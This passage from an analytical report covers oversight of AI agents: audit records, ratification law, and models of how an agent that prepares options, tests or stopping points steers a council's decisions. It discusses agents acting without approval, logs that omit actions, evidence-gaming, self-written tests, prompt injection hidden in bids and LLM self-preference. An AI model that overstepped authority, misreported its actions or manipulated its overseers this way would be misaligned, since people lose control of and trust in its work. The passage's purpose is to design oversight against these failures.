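A full record also needs to include blocked attempts, revisions and approvals, as well as completed acts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose log shows only that it queried customer records and then sent an email. Both entries look harmless, but a policy check may have blocked the agent's first draft before the agent reworded it and a person approved the new version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

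### The case of the two emails

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how an auditor could check for approval. A firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao first makes the claim specific enough to check by defining four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

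The revised claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so the person doesn't have to answer a prompt for each.

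The auditor has three records, each from a different source. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

Email tx-19 complied with the policy. The agent's log lists a grant for it, and the authorization server recorded a user's approval of that grant, for the same recipient and file, at 10:02:11. The gateway recorded delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash.

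Two days later, the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under the user's account, but no reference to a grant. The gateway's records show that the email went out. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for tx-23, so the email violated the policy.

The user may have wanted to send tx-23. If someone entitled to release the document typed "yes" in the chat, the agent might have had actual authority, since agency law doesn't usually require authority to be given in a particular form. But the firm's policy required better proof. The only evidence of that "yes" comes from the agent's own interface, and it doesn't show that the user knew which file was going to whom.

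| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | Approval for this recipient and file | Delivered | Complied |
| tx-23 | Chat confirmation only | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

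Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim about March as a whole. The claim is contradicted if the records show even one violation, so tx-23 is enough. It is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable, because the firm lost an hour of the authorization server's log while moving its storage, and the grant for tx-31 may have been in it. An auditor who reported tx-31 as a violation would be treating a lost record as proof that nobody had approved the email.

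### How a tamper-proof log can be incomplete

The agent's log in this example has a valid signature and a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The log passes these checks even though it is missing the fourth email. The agent may have sent the email by a route it didn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

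Zhao proves that better signatures can't solve this problem. The proof assumes that the people being audited write their own log and may leave things out. Imagine two versions of March:

- The agent sends two emails, both with grants, and logs them.
- The agent sends the same two emails and a third without a grant, and logs only the first two.

The logs in the two versions are identical, and both have valid signatures. An auditor who read only the log would be wrong in the second version if they called the claim supported, and wrong in the first if they called it contradicted, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Giving an outsider a copy of each entry would expose later changes to the log, but not an email that was never logged.

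An experiment that Zhao cites gives this some practical support. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Zhao's own example is a teaching case, and nobody has yet tested whether real auditors reach better verdicts with the method.

The remedy is a second record, written by something the agent can't control or bypass. The council could ask its electronic signature provider for a list of signed documents and compare it with the agent's log.

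Reconstructing a missing record is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' writing so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed text with 82% to 87% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5% when the researchers removed all the labels identifying the agents. Even perfect attribution would not show who had permission to send the text.

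### Traces without remedies

Someone who lets an agent act first needs a way to stop, reverse or challenge what it does. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) checked whether 63 public documents about agents describe such controls. The documents included 46 research papers, as well as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
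|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential act | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to contest the act | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three of the rows leave out one document to which the feature didn't apply.)

The gap is smaller when partial descriptions are included. Traces then appear in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46, recovery in 40 and a way to contest in 29. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback but didn't specify when the review happened or which effects were reversible. The coding rules were fairly strict. For example, retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, because sending an email again doesn't retract the first one.

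The audit's sample isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to study. One person did the main coding, and no independent second coder checked its reliability. The companies may also have controls that they don't describe in public, and a research paper about how well an agent uses a browser wouldn't normally cover a complaints procedure. The counts therefore can't show how many deployed agents lack a remedy, but they do suggest that a buyer who reads the public material will learn much more about an agent's activity than about how to reverse it.

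People who never chose to use an agent may be the least able to challenge what it does. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking for several travellers at one customer's request. The airline may have a perfect record of the change, but that record is of little use to another traveller who doesn't know that an agent was involved or which record to ask about. Only one document clearly described a way to contest a decision, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than agents.

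### Approval after the fact

Supporters of acting first can reply that the log is meant to help somebody with authority approve the act later, not to grant authority itself. The law already recognizes such approval as ratification. *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, from the American Law Institute, quotes the definition in section 4.01 of the Restatement, under which ratification gives an earlier act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. If an employee signs the council's contract without authority on Monday and the council ratifies it on Friday, the contract binds the council from Monday.

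Sections 4.01 to 4.06 set out the requirements for ratification. The principal must express assent or behave in a way that justifies assuming it. The person who acted must have been an agent or have claimed to act as one. The principal must have existed at the time of the act, and must have legal capacity and know the material facts when ratifying it. The approval must come before it would be unfair to the other side.

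DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains these conditions in *Ratification* as a compromise between the principal's consent and fairness to the third party. The knowledge requirement protects consent, because a principal who doesn't know what the agent agreed to can't choose to accept it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, also requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events.

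Consent also has to identify what the principal is approving. DeMott notes that a principal can give general consent in advance but can't ratify past acts with open-ended consent. A council can tell an employee to buy whatever stationery the office needs next month, but it can't ratify "whatever the employee did last month". This weakens the claim that acting first saves time. Someone who ratifies a contract properly has to read about as much as someone who approves it beforehand, and has fewer alternatives if they object.

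*Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, shows how specific the consent may have to be. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without the client's authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that by keeping this money, the client had ratified the settlement. The court held that this was unclear without further fact-finding, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the money would mean approving the settlement.

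### Silence over a long log

Suppose the council's agent takes 400 actions a day and an officer receives a log of 2,000 lines every Friday. Line 1,312 records that the agent accepted a new arbitration clause. The officer doesn't reply, but reading the whole log at 16 seconds a line would take her about nine hours, so she probably hasn't seen the entry. A one-page summary wouldn't help if the agent wrote it and left out the clause.

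DeMott explains that a principal who learns of an unauthorized act and stays silent hasn't shown consent, even with full knowledge of the facts. But past dealings may give a supplier good reason to treat silence as acceptance, and keeping the benefit of a deal can also imply consent. If the council learns about the contract and keeps using the software for six months, a court might well find that it ratified the contract.

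The knowledge rule in section 4.06 also protects only people who didn't realize they lacked information. An officer who knows she hasn't read the log and approves it anyway may bear the risk of whatever it contains. That is fair to the supplier, but it doesn't mean anyone at the council has considered the arbitration clause.

If a principal knows that an agent keeps doing something and never objects, the agent may reasonably conclude that it has permission to continue. A council that ratifies one unauthorized purchase should therefore say whether the agent may make similar purchases in the future.

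### What later approval can't repair

Waiting to ratify can be unfair to the other side. Suppose the agent commits the council to pay a supplier 50,000. If the market price rises to 55,000, the council can ratify and keep the bargain. If the price falls to 45,000, it can refuse and buy elsewhere. The supplier has turned down other customers in the meantime and does badly either way, unless apparent authority already binds the council.

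Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways. The Restatement lets the supplier withdraw before the council ratifies, while in English law a later ratification overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the supplier demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Most of the systems DeMott discusses also stop the principal from ratifying only the terms it likes, so the council couldn't ratify the price and leave out the arbitration clause unless the supplier agreed.

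Kleinberger states that a program can't legally be an agent, so ratification is only an analogy for AI agents, which could matter in court. In a case the American Law Institute describes, a company had sent illegal text-message advertisements, and the plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified them. The court held that a business couldn't ratify the act of someone who neither was its agent nor claimed to be. The council could still make a new agreement with the supplier, but it would normally take effect only from the date it was made.

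Later approval also cannot undo an action. If a director of the firm in Zhao's example approves tx-23 the next morning, the firm may accept responsibility for it, but the press still has the document. The email still violates P-7, which required approval before sending. The firm should keep it on record as an out-of-authorization action, since the agent may next send out a document that nobody wants to release.

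### What records are good for

An organization that decides in advance what its agents may do still needs records to check whether they stayed within those limits. Records also help people reverse mistakes and compensate those affected. They can also show that a spending limit is too high, or that an agent keeps paying slightly too much. Nian and colleagues are right that nobody can hold the people behind an agent to account without evidence of what it did, but this does not show that records can replace prior permission.

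Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. This duty starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Article 14 duty to design for human oversight. Because the Act imposes both duties, a company can't satisfy Article 14 merely by keeping good logs.

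Article 12 also leaves open which records would settle a particular claim and who should write them, as Zhao points out. A company might comply with a log like the one in the email example, even if nobody outside the agent's own system could confirm that it was complete. The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, where the log has to identify the people who verified a match.

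More logging reduces privacy for the people whose data ends up in the log. A complete trace of an office agent's activity could include private messages, medical details and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's work. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each group only the part of the record it needs. An auditor might see the policy version and the approval, while a traveller might see the change to their own booking, who was responsible for it and how to challenge it.

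Organizations can also use the same software to check permission before an act. Zhao suggests that the firm's mail gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers an email. This check would have held back tx-23 until someone approved it properly. Nian and colleagues' figure of 8.3 milliseconds already includes a policy check, so the extra delay could be very small for an email like tx-19 that somebody has already approved.

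## When presenting options and gathering evidence becomes deciding

If the council's signature provider checked for a grant, as Zhao suggests for the mail gateway, the agent couldn't sign the contract until somebody had approved it. But the check would not cover the agent's earlier choices about whom to ask for bids, which bids to drop and which facts to show the officer. A common rule of thumb is that agents may make these choices freely, because they only prepare the decision and a person still makes it. The rule works well only if the material the agent prepares leaves that person more than one sensible answer.

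### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the contract renewal, the agent acquires information by finding suppliers and collecting bids, and analyses it by comparing prices and estimating the risk of a data breach. Under the usual rule, the agent may act only after the officer has selected a supplier.

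But the officer can choose only among the suppliers the agent found, and can judge them only on what it measured. If the agent searched only for firms that already sell to councils, she never sees a newer, cheaper firm. She keeps the formal right to decide, but the agent may have much of the real control. In a summary of research on agents in supply chains, Trumpler and colleagues count interpreting and prioritizing information as a form of delegated authority, with a person checking the interpretation.

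Requiring a council decision for every web search would be absurd. Two models from economics and political science, one about options and one about evidence, help show which kinds of preparation give the preparer power over the decision.

### One offer, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a level of spending to voters. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the officials don't control.

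Suppose the council most wants to spend 50,000 a year on its software. If it rejects the agent's proposal, it keeps a basic package that costs 20,000, which is 30,000 less than it wants to spend. The council judges each option only by how far its cost is above or below 50,000, so it will accept any proposal that costs between 20,000 and 80,000.

If the agent proposes 79, the council's loss from accepting is 29, so it says yes. (At exactly 80 the two losses are equal, and Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes.) The council knew the amount, was free to refuse, and chose correctly between the two outcomes it was offered. But it will spend 29 more than it wanted and is barely better off than if it had refused.

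The worse the fallback, the more the agent can get approved. For any fallback below 50, the highest proposal that passes is 100 minus the fallback:

| Spending if the council rejects | Highest proposal that passes | Excess over what the council wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

There is some evidence that real voters behave this way. Before 1987, Oregon school districts were often left with little or no money if voters rejected their budgets. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

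The ceiling of 80 also depends on the council understanding what it would get. Lupia (1992) found that when voters are uncertain about a proposal, the only proposer can, under some conditions, make them choose between the status quo and the proposer's own favourite. That favourite need not be close to what any voter wants. A council that can't tell what a package at 95 contains might approve it.

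An agent can produce this result without preferring large budgets. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. Similarly, an officer might tell the agent to find the most secure system the council is likely to approve. If more secure systems cost more, an agent that follows this instruction well will end up at about 79.

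Adding an option at 50 removes the power completely, because the council then picks 50 and loses nothing. But the number of options is a poor measure of how much choice someone has. If the agent offers packages at 76, 78 and 79, the council will take the one at 76, and an officer who has compared three quotes may feel she has done her job.

An extra option can steer the choice. In the attraction effect, people shift towards an option when somebody adds another that is clearly inferior to it but not to its rival. For example, a bid at 79 may look more attractive beside one at 85 for the same package. Researchers have documented the effect in human recruiters, and Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, finds that it can also bias language models choosing among job candidates. A supplier might therefore improve its chances by entering a second,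 deliberately worse bid, which would influence the agent's shortlist before the officer saw it.

### What a shortlist has to include

The officer can ask for the package at 50 only if she knows it exists, so the agent should tell her how it searched and what it dropped. Suppose the agent found 40 suppliers. It dropped 25 that don't sell this kind of software, 8 whose prices were over the limit the officer had approved, and 4 whose security certificates had lapsed, which left 3. A sentence about each group, with the suppliers' names, would be enough. Dropping the first 33 took no judgment, but the agent should ask about the 4 with lapsed certificates before dropping them, because waiving the certificate requirement is a reserved decision.

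The list should also include doing nothing, with an accurate account of what would follow. This alone won't protect the council, which could always reject the proposal in the example and still accepted 79. But leaving out that option is worse, because an officer who thinks she has to pick something might approve a package at 90. Similarly, if the agent writes that a rejection would leave staff "without software", when they would keep the basic package, the council may act as if its fallback were 0 and approve anything up to 100.

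The most useful protection in the model is letting people add their own options. The agent then has to assess any supplier the officer adds as thoroughly as the ones it found. She also has to receive the shortlist early enough for a new supplier to bid, because an "other" box on the day before the contract expires gives her no real alternative.

An agent should make clear when it is recommending something and keep the recommendation separate from the facts. If it writes "Supplier B is the best choice", it is relying on a ranking of values that the council may never have set. It could instead write "Supplier B is the best choice if better security is worth an extra 8,000 a year", so that the council can decide whether it is. An agent can also recommend a supplier implicitly, by listing it first, describing it at greater length or ticking its box in advance. If the order has no meaning, the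 agent could list suppliers alphabetically or at random.

### True results from a chosen test

Even if the list of suppliers is fair, the agent chooses what the council learns about each one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how much influence such a choice gives when every reported result is true. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge, but the analysis applies equally well to an agent reporting on suppliers.

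Suppose the council assesses 100 suppliers one at a time. It knows that 30 are sound and 70 are not, but can't tell which are which. It signs with a supplier if it is at least 50% confident that the supplier is sound. Without any evidence, it signs with nobody, because it is only 30% confident in each. If it had a perfect test, it would sign with the 30 sound ones.

Now suppose the agent chooses the test and favours whatever gets the most contracts signed. Its best choice is a test that every sound supplier passes and 3 in 7 unsound suppliers also pass, so 30 of each pass. The agent hides nothing and reports no false results. The council knows all of this and correctly works out that a supplier who passes has a 50% chance of being sound. So it signs with all 60, twice as many as it would with a perfect test.

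The agent's evidence doesn't help the council judge more suppliers correctly. If the council rejects everyone without testing, it is right about the 70 unsound suppliers. If it uses the agent's test, it is right about the 30 sound suppliers it signs with and the 40 unsound ones that fail, which is also 70.

A council that can commit itself to a stricter standard will get a better test, because the agent has to screen out more unsound suppliers to get anyone signed. In general, the share signed is 30% divided by the confidence the council requires:

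| Confidence the council requires | Suppliers signed out of 100 | Unsound suppliers among them | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

Real councils may do worse or better than the model predicts. An officer who doesn't know how easy the test is may do worse, by treating a pass as much stronger evidence than it is. Others may do better, because an agent has no reason to pick the most flattering test unless something pushes it that way, such as training that rewarded it for completing renewals, or a supplier who provides the test. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) considers the risk greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. For instance, a coding agent may repair a flaw and then write the tests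 that its repair passes.

The officer can protect herself quite well by asking how often an unsound supplier would pass the test. In the example it would pass 3 times in 7, or about 43%, which would make most people want another test. If the agent can't estimate the figure, it should tell her so. She can also have someone with no stake in the result choose the test before any results come in. A customer reference is a familiar weak test, because even a poor supplier can usually name two satisfied customers.

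### Choosing when to stop looking

An agent can have the same influence without designing a test. In *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), one person gathers evidence piece by piece and immediately shares each piece with a second person, who makes the decision. The first person controls only when the search stops. The main example is a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call a vote.

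The council's agent could check a supplier's references one at a time and pass on every reply. If the council's confidence in the supplier reaches 50%, the agent stops and asks for a signature. If the replies are bad, it keeps checking in case better ones follow, and gives up only when it is nearly certain that the supplier is unsound.

One can work out how often this succeeds from the fact that honest evidence doesn't change average confidence. Some suppliers will look better after the search and others worse, but across all of them the average has to stay at 30%. If a share q of suppliers ends at 50% and the rest end close to 0%, then:

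0.5 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0.3, so q = 0.6

The agent again gets 60% of suppliers signed. Brocas and Carrillo prove that the chance of success doesn't depend on how informative each piece of evidence is, as long as the pieces are small. Stronger evidence only gets the agent to one of its stopping points sooner. Brocas and Carrillo also assume that searching uses no resources, which is closer to the truth for an AI agent than for a committee.

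Requiring the agent to share everything it finds doesn't solve this problem. If the council knows that the agent is withholding a report, the council can assume the report is bad. But if the agent stops searching, it knows no more than the council does, so the council can't infer anything about the supplier from its silence. In a University of Southern California news release, Brocas gives the example of a drug company that may have to publish all its findings but can decide not to run follow-up trials if early trials show no short-term side effects.

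The simplest protection is a stopping rule set before the search starts, such as three references for every bidder or all references that arrive by a certain date. The agent can ask to continue if the results are unclear, but it shouldn't search longer for the bidders it ranks highly.

It also helps if the officer can easily check things herself. If finding out the truth would cost the council a quarter as much as a wrong decision, the council would investigate whenever the agent left its confidence between 25% and 75%. To avoid an investigation, the agent has to keep searching until the council's confidence reaches 75%, which lowers the share signed from 60% to 40%. Brocas and Carrillo find that this kind of influence shrinks as the decider's own search gets cheaper and disappears when it is free. In their model the decider never has to investigate, because the possibility is enough to make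 the other side provide more evidence. An officer who has the referees' phone numbers therefore has some protection even if she seldom calls.

### When looking is itself an act

The agent's search can affect more than the council's decision. To find out whether a bidder is reliable, the agent might read five years of staff emails about the firm, write to its former customers and pay 300 for a credit report. These acts affect people whether or not the council signs with the bidder, so the agent needs separate authority for them, even if it is only doing research.

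Staff emails about a supplier may also contain complaints about colleagues or the reason someone was on sick leave. The IT department may have given the agent access to the mailboxes so that it could schedule meetings. The agent can then technically read the emails, but it has no authority to search them for opinions about suppliers. European data-protection law generally prohibits an organization from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. If the agent puts what it read into a summary, it spreads the information further.

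Contacting people can do harm even when the question is reasonable. If an agent asks a bidder's customer whether the firm has ever lost data, the customer learns that the council is considering the firm and may have doubts about it, and the agent can't take the message back. Messages to a supplier can also raise the problem of apparent authority. The AuthorizationBench agent that posted a user's private code to a forum was also gathering evidence, because the user had asked it to find a fault.

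Buying a credit report spends the council's money like any other purchase, so the agent needs a budget for the whole search as well as a limit for each item.

An instruction to collect bids carries some implied authority. It surely covers asking a bidder for a missing page, and probably covers reading public company records. The case for contacting the bidder's customers or the council's own staff is much weaker. An agent that searches unsupervised for a week has a lot of autonomy, but that doesn't entitle it to read more than it could on the first day. The officer could settle most of these questions with a short grant of authority that names the records the agent may use, the people it may contact and the total it may spend.

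### How far people follow the agent

In the models, people weigh evidence perfectly and still lose control of the outcome. Real people may also give too much weight to the agent's recommendations. Most of the recent evidence comes from hiring, where a recruiter reading a shortlist is in much the same position as the council's officer.

The largest effect comes from an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. When people chose among job candidates without AI recommendations, they selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a system that favoured candidates of a particular race, they selected those candidates up to 90% of the time. The typical effect was presumably smaller, since 90% was the highest rate. Still, the result suggests that labelling a recommendation as one, although necessary, may not stop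 it from influencing people's choices.

*BiasLab* also tested the models' own leanings on workplace questions and found that they uniformly favoured using AI in hiring. It advises organizations not to rely on a language model's assessment when deciding whether to adopt one. The same caution applies if the council's agent compares software with and without AI features.

Bias can also enter before a person sees any options. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested how language models evaluate résumés written by themselves, by other models and by people, controlling for content quality. The models consistently favoured their own writing, and the measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to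 be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. No human recruiter was involved, so the study can't show who would have got the job. But a recruiter can't easily correct for an applicant who never appeared on the shortlist. If suppliers use language models to write their bids, the council's agent could favour some of them for the same reason.

Summaries probably have a similar effect, although the evidence is less direct. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved far more unsafe requests when they saw only a short description than when they also had the full log. The descriptions were all accurate, but they left out what a careful person would have wanted to know.

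These studies don't settle how to present a recommendation well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that an interface can anchor reviewers on a model's score, make unsupported reasons look authoritative, or lead people to spend their effort confirming the result. The review recommends randomized comparisons that include people working alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to the evidence. Researchers should record how serious the errors are as well as how often reviewers correct them.

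The council could run a small version of this itself by having an officer rank the bids for some purchases before she sees the agent's recommendation. If her first ranking often differs from the agent's but her final choice almost never does, the agent may be making more of the decision than anyone intended. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, so someone would need to review those cases.

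### Human staff shape decisions too

Officers have always written shortlists and decided when they had enough references. In the models, those who hold this kind of power are all human: a superintendent, a prosecutor and a committee chair. If the council trusts a junior officer to prepare a decision, one can fairly ask why it should demand more from software.

Human judgment isn't a safe standard of comparison either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overruled job test results more often seemed to make worse hires. It also cites a study of an online labour market in which algorithmic recommendations raised the share of vacancies that employers filled. An agent that searches 40 suppliers may well give the officer a better choice than a colleague who phones the 3 firms he already knows.

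Dykstra answers the objection by arguing that delegation to people comes with safeguards that institutions built up over centuries, while software comes without them. A colleague who prepares a misleading shortlist can be questioned and disciplined. People also tend to signal doubt by hedging or asking for help, and their colleagues learn to read these signs, but current AI systems write much as fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. An outsider has to deceive or bribe an officer to influence her, whereas a supplier can try to influence an agent by hiding a few lines of text in a bid.

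A manager can read the one shortlist an officer might prepare in a week, but an agent can prepare a hundred in an afternoon. Dykstra argues that reviews designed for human output can't handle that volume.

Uniformity seems the hardest difference to fix. Officers in 300 councils have different habits, so a supplier that one of them overlooks may do well with another. If all 300 councils use the same model and it ranks a certain style of bid higher, the same firms could lose everywhere. Each council would be unlikely to notice, because it sees only its own shortlist.

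Software is in some ways easier to inspect than an officer. The council can save a record of every search, and it can remove the suppliers' names, shuffle the bids and run the comparison again, whereas an officer can't forget the first version and start afresh. The same model would probably repeat its own preferences, however, so an occasional comparison by a different model or a person would reveal more than another run. These tests cost little money, but they protect the council only if somebody is responsible for running them.

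### What the agent may do, disclose and refer

The council's existing checks on its officers therefore aren't enough for an agent, but the council can still let agents prepare decisions. The limits below suit a choice as large as the software contract. For printer paper, the council could approve the criteria and a budget once and let the agent handle the rest.

| Part of the work | The agent may | It must disclose | It must refer to a person with authority |
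|---|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Search under approved criteria | Where it looked and when it stopped | Any change to the criteria |
| Dropping options | Remove those that clearly fail a criterion | Each option it dropped, and why | Borderline cases and possible exceptions |
| Comparing and recommending | Estimate costs and risks, and suggest a choice | Its assumptions, the values behind the suggestion and the result of doing nothing | How to rank the values, if nobody has set this |
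| Testing claims | Run the agreed tests up to the agreed stopping point | All the results, and how often a bad option would pass | A different test, or an earlier or later stop |
| Reading private data | Use the records its grant names for this purpose | Which records it used | Access to anything else personal or confidential |
| Contacting people | Put routine questions to the people its grant covers | That it is an AI agent, and that it can't commit the council | New contacts, promises and confidential details |
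| Spending on the search | Buy what it needs within a total budget | What it bought and what remains | Anything over the budget |
| Choosing and signing | Draft the contract | Every change from the old contract | The choice of supplier and the signature |

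## What an agent may do when a deadline passes

The agent might refer the choice of supplier to the right officer and still get no answer. Suppose the old contract expires on 31 March. The agent sends her the complete file on 1 March and asks for a decision by the 15th, but by the 16th she hasn't replied. An instruction to "enforce the deadline" could mean five different things, and they don't all need the same authority.

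### Five ways to enforce a deadline

The agent can remind the officer without new authority, because the decision stays with her. But if it writes "If I hear nothing by Friday, I will sign," it is making a new rule that silence counts as approval, which it has no right to do.

The agent can escalate, which means asking somebody else to decide. It needs to know in advance whom it may ask, because that person will see confidential bids. If it tries people until one replies, it may show the bids to someone who isn't authorized to see them, such as an intern.

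An agent can enforce a deadline, for example by accepting no more bids after noon on a published date. It needs no further approval if someone entitled to set the date did so. If a bid arrives four minutes late because the council's own website failed, a person should decide whether to accept it, because that would be an exception.

When a deadline passes, an agent can apply a default that someone chose earlier, such as "if nobody answers, extend the old contract by a month". The agent is then carrying out that person's decision. The default covers only the situation its author had in mind, so if the supplier has since doubled its monthly price, the agent has to ask again.

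Finally, the agent can choose the outcome by signing with the supplier it prefers. It needs fresh authority to do this, because the passing of the 15 March deadline doesn't give it a right to sign that it lacked before.

The last two acts might both be logged as "no response, proceeding". The council can tell them apart by asking who decided beforehand that the agent would proceed without a response. If nobody did, the agent made the choice.

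### The ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale. The first six levels below follow the list in Dawes (2020), and the last four follow the version that Parasuraman and colleagues used in 2000.

1. The person does the whole task.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person chooses whether to perform it.
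5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and performs it unless the person stops it within a given time.
7. The computer acts and then tells the person.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

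The computer selects the same action at levels 5 and 6, and the person can stop it at either level. If the person does nothing, the computer carries out the action at level 6 but not at level 5.

An agent that reminds or escalates can stay at level 5. If it treats silence as approval, it is working at level 6. If it chooses the outcome itself, it is working at level 7 or higher. Closing bidding is also a level 7 act, but a narrow one, because a person set the date. Level 6 depends on the person seeing the message in time. If the officer is on a long flight while her time to object runs out, the agent is in practice working at level 7.

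### What silence costs

Which default works better depends on how people would have answered. Suppose an organization's agents send 200 approval requests a week, and people answer 70% of them in time and refuse 5% of those they answer. If the 60 unanswered requests resemble the others, people would have approved 57 and refused 3.

If silence means yes, 60 acts go ahead that nobody decided, and about 3 of them are unwanted. If silence means no, about 57 wanted acts have to wait. Let H be the average cost of an unwanted act and D the average cost of a delay. Silence as consent is cheaper only if:

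3 × H < 57 × D, or H < 19 × D

If a delay wastes ten minutes, an unwanted act has to waste less than about three hours of work on average. Putting a document in the wrong folder probably meets that condition, but signing the wrong contract doesn't.

The weak point is the assumption that unanswered requests resemble answered ones. People may put off the difficult requests, or stay silent because they dislike a proposal and don't want to argue about it. More of the 60 would then be unwanted. They may also skip requests that look obviously fine, which would have the opposite effect. The limit of 19 changes quickly with the share that people would have refused:

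| Share of unanswered requests that people would have refused | Unwanted acts if silence means yes | Delayed acts if silence means no | Silence as yes is cheaper if an unwanted act costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 59.4 | 99 delays |
| 5% | 3 | 57 | 19 delays |
| 10% | 6 | 54 | 9 delays |
| 20% | 12 | 48 | 4 delays |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 1 delay |

To estimate what share of unanswered requests people would have refused, an organization can take a sample of those requests and ask people how they would have answered. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if people would have refused none of 30 requests, the true share could still be nearly 10%.

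An average can also hide one very harmful mistake. If two of the three unwanted acts each do as much harm as 5 delays and the third does as much as 100, the total harm equals 110 delays, well above the 57 that a default of "no" would cause. It therefore makes sense to set the default separately for each type of act.

The default may also affect who answers. If silence counts as approval, officers who disagree with a request have a strong reason to reply and those who agree have little, so a larger share of the unanswered requests should be ones officers would approve. But this is true only if officers read the requests, and approval fatigue makes that doubtful.

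This calculation can help a person with authority choose a default, but it doesn't entitle the agent to choose one, even if the agent's figures are right.

### How strongly defaults influence people

Defaults also influence people who do read the request. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The overall effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of about 27 percentage points.

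The default had a reliable positive effect in 46 datasets, no reliable effect in 10, and the opposite effect in 2. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily see an agent's default as both, for instance if the agent recommends renewing with the council's current supplier.

The time people have to decide also seems to matter. In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when that time was short, and a trivial one or none when it was longer. A busy officer given two weeks' notice may still spend only ten seconds on the request. Even so, an agent that could set both the default and the deadline could have considerable influence over the answer, which is a good reason to let it set neither.

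### When the law treats silence as yes

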